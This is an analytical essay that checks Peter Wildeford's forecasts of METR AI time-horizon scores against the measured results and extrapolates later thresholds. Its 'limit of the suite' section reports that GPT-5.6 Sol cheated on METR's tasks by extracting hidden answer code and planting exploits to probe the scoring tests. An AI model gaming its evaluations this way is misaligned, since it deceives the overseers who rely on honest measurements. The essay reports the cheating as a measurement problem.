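Wildeford gave no probability for the range in his short post, so it's hard to say how much the miss should count against him. His 90% range for GPT-5 spanned a factor of 3.1, while his range of 2 to 4 hours for Claude spanned a factor of 2. If he was as uncertain about Claude as he had been about GPT-5, the narrower range would be roughly a 70% range, and a well-calibrated forecaster would miss about three such ranges in ten.

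Wildeford didn't say which model he started from, but his forecast was probably too high because he extrapolated from GPT-5. Extending GPT-5's 137 minutes by the 53 days between the two releases gives 3 hours 5 minutes with a four-month doubling time, which is almost exactly the midpoint of his range. A seven-month doubling time gives 2 hours 43 minutes. Both are too high because Anthropic's models had been scoring below OpenAI's. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 114 minutes and GPT-5 scored 138, though they were released only two days apart. Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 75 minutes in May, gives 1 hour 55 minutes with a seven-month doubling time.

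### The enlarged suite and the revised scores

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the new suite, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

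The new suite made the scores of recent models somewhat more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also raised GPT-5's score by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new scores measure a slightly different quantity.

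The table shows both of Wildeford's known forecasts against the first and the revised scores.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast published | 8 August 2025, after the result | 7 October 2025 |
| Forecast | 2h 54m (90% range: 1h 24m to 4h 24m) | 2h to 4h (no probability) |
| First result | 2h 17m | 1h 53m |
| Verdict | Inside the range | Seven minutes below |
| Revised result | 3h 34m, enlarged suite | 2h 2m, original suite |
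| Verdict on the revised result | Inside the range | Two minutes above the lower end |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score on the enlarged suite in METR's January comparison. Its revised figure of 122 minutes comes from the original suite, with an interval from 59 minutes to 4 hours 12 minutes, which covers Wildeford's entire range. When METR ran the original tasks on Inspect, a different evaluation program, the model scored 164 minutes. METR found significant differences between the two programs for only two models, neither of them Sonnet 4.5, so much of that 42-minute gap is probably noise. Wildeford was forecasting the figure METR was about to publish, and he missed it, but another run of the same test could easily have produced a score within his range.

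Under the revised scores, the central forecast for GPT-5 is 19% too low instead of 27% too high. The revision also changes which growth rate from o3 fits GPT-5 better. On the original scores, a seven-month doubling time came within four minutes of GPT-5's result, which misleadingly suggested that the slower rate had worked better. On the enlarged suite, o3 scores 121 minutes, so a four-month doubling time gives 3 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5, which is 7% too high, while a seven-month doubling time gives 2 hours 55 minutes, which is 18% too low.

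### The models of November 2025

No forecast by Wildeford for Grok 4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3 or Claude Opus 4.5 has turned up. His known record on named models therefore consists of two forecasts, which are too few to establish much, as results from that November show.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later. Extending GPT-5's first score with a four-month doubling time gives 4 hours 7 minutes for the OpenAI model and 4 hours 15 minutes for Anthropic's. METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. The same method would have been 52% too high for one model and 12% too low for the other. (If Wildeford had meant "Claude 4.5" to include Opus, his range would have been too low for that model by 49 minutes.)

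*How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A reader in the discussion thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models had progressed in 2025. Most of the tasks between two and four hours were about cybersecurity, and Claude did poorly on them. A developer could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it more on cybersecurity exercises, without making it much better at other software work.

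Growth rates over such short periods also vary widely with the task suite. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 102 days on the original suite and 188 days on the enlarged one. The difference is smaller over longer periods. For models released since 2023, METR found doubling times of 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the enlarged one.

### When the horizon reached a day or a week

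No known statement by Wildeford gives a date for a horizon of a working day, week or month. The dates below are extrapolations that assume steady growth from GPT-5. Two columns start from its first score of 137 minutes, which a forecaster in August 2025 would have used, and one starts from its revised score of 214 minutes.

| Horizon | Four-month doubling, first score | Seven-month doubling, first score | Four-month doubling, revised score | Later result |
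|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | March 2026 | August 2026 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: about 12 hours |
| 16 hours | July 2026 | March 2027 | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026: at least 16 hours |
| 40 hours (a work week) | December 2026 | December 2027 | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026: about a work week |
| 167 hours (a work month) | September 2027 | March 2029 | June 2027 | Beyond the level reported in November 2026 |

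In August 2025, a forecast based on four-month doubling would have put each of the first three thresholds slightly too late, and one based on seven-month doubling would have put them between six months and more than a year too late. But some of the models' apparent lead over these forecasts comes from the change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's score by 55%. That increase alone moves the four-month dates about 11 weeks earlier. Starting from the revised score, four-month doubling gives about 10 hours for early February 2026. Opus 4.6 was still ahead of that, but by much less than with the original score.

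Mixing the suites distorts growth rates even more. Opus 4.6 first scored about 14.5 hours on the enlarged suite. Compared with GPT-5's score on the same suite, that means a doubling every 90 days, which matches the trend since 2024. Using GPT-5's score on the original suite instead would give a doubling every 68 days.

On 3 March 2026, METR lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting an error in how it fitted the curve of success against task length. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model has few failures to show where its curve should fall, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR explained that month that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave GPT-5 at 2 hours 51 minutes, well inside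 Wildeford's range, so the correction does not affect the verdict on his GPT-5 forecast.

Other reasonable choices would have changed Opus 4.6's horizon more. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of four machine learning problems on which the model did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Adjusting for noise in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes, though this estimate is very uncertain. When METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its horizon counterintuitively fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures.

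It is therefore uncertain whether Opus 4.6 really crossed the eight-hour mark. It did cross it on METR's published estimate, and forecasts of METR's numbers have to be scored against that estimate.

### The limit of the suite

By the spring of 2026, the leading models' time horizons were close to the length of METR's longest tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's score was effectively a lower bound, so it can be used to show that a forecast was too low, but not too high.

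A month later, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a shortened evaluation on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, partly because of further evidence from Anthropic. This supports the trend less strongly than a measured horizon would, because a wide range of scores would also have been consistent with the trend.

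Cheating caused a separate problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) began a normal evaluation but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so a forecast of the model's horizon would have been partly a forecast of METR's scoring decisions. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to score its work.

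The reported figures from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues are rounded. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology publication The Information and reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This is only slightly faster than the four-month doubling time that reproduces Wildeford's GPT-5 forecast. The update is again a different test, with much longer tasks, so dividing a work week by GPT-5's 137 minutes would not give a reliable growth rate.

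The update also covered tasks that are hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Wildeford's warning that software skills overstate progress towards AGI, though two kinds of task are too few to show by how much.

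### Other forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra had more recent data than Wildeford when she forecast in January 2026 that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but her forecast was still too low. Opus 4.5 had the highest score at the time, about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explained that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

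Extending Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to the end of December gives about 18 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months and 47 hours if it doubles every four. If the work week reported in November means 40 hours, the four-month estimate was much closer. Opus 4.6 reached half of her figure for the year within weeks of the forecast.

Forecasters also underestimated the 80% horizon. According to Todd, most members of LEAP, a forecasting panel, expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours appeared on track in October. He said his earlier forecasts were too low partly because he had placed them halfway between the slow long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024. The faster trend alone would have given better forecasts, though hedging between the two was sensible in early 2025.

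### AGI in 2027

In October 2025, Wildeford also thought that AGI would not arrive in 2027 but that progress had not stalled. Sonnet 4.5 scored 63% higher than Sonnet 4 had four months earlier. Its score was lower than GPT-5's from two months earlier, which some readers took as a sign that exponential growth was levelling off, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line. Opus 4.5 then set a new record in November, and growth stayed fast through 2026.

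The first part of his view remains open until the end of 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months from GPT-5's first score, it would reach about 330 hours, or two months of work, by then. This part of his view, like his 2033 median, therefore implies either slower growth or a high bar for AGI.

I found no later revision of Wildeford's date, but other forecasters revised theirs as the scores came in. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. He defined this as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Part of the change came from lowering the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that moves the date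 about six months earlier.
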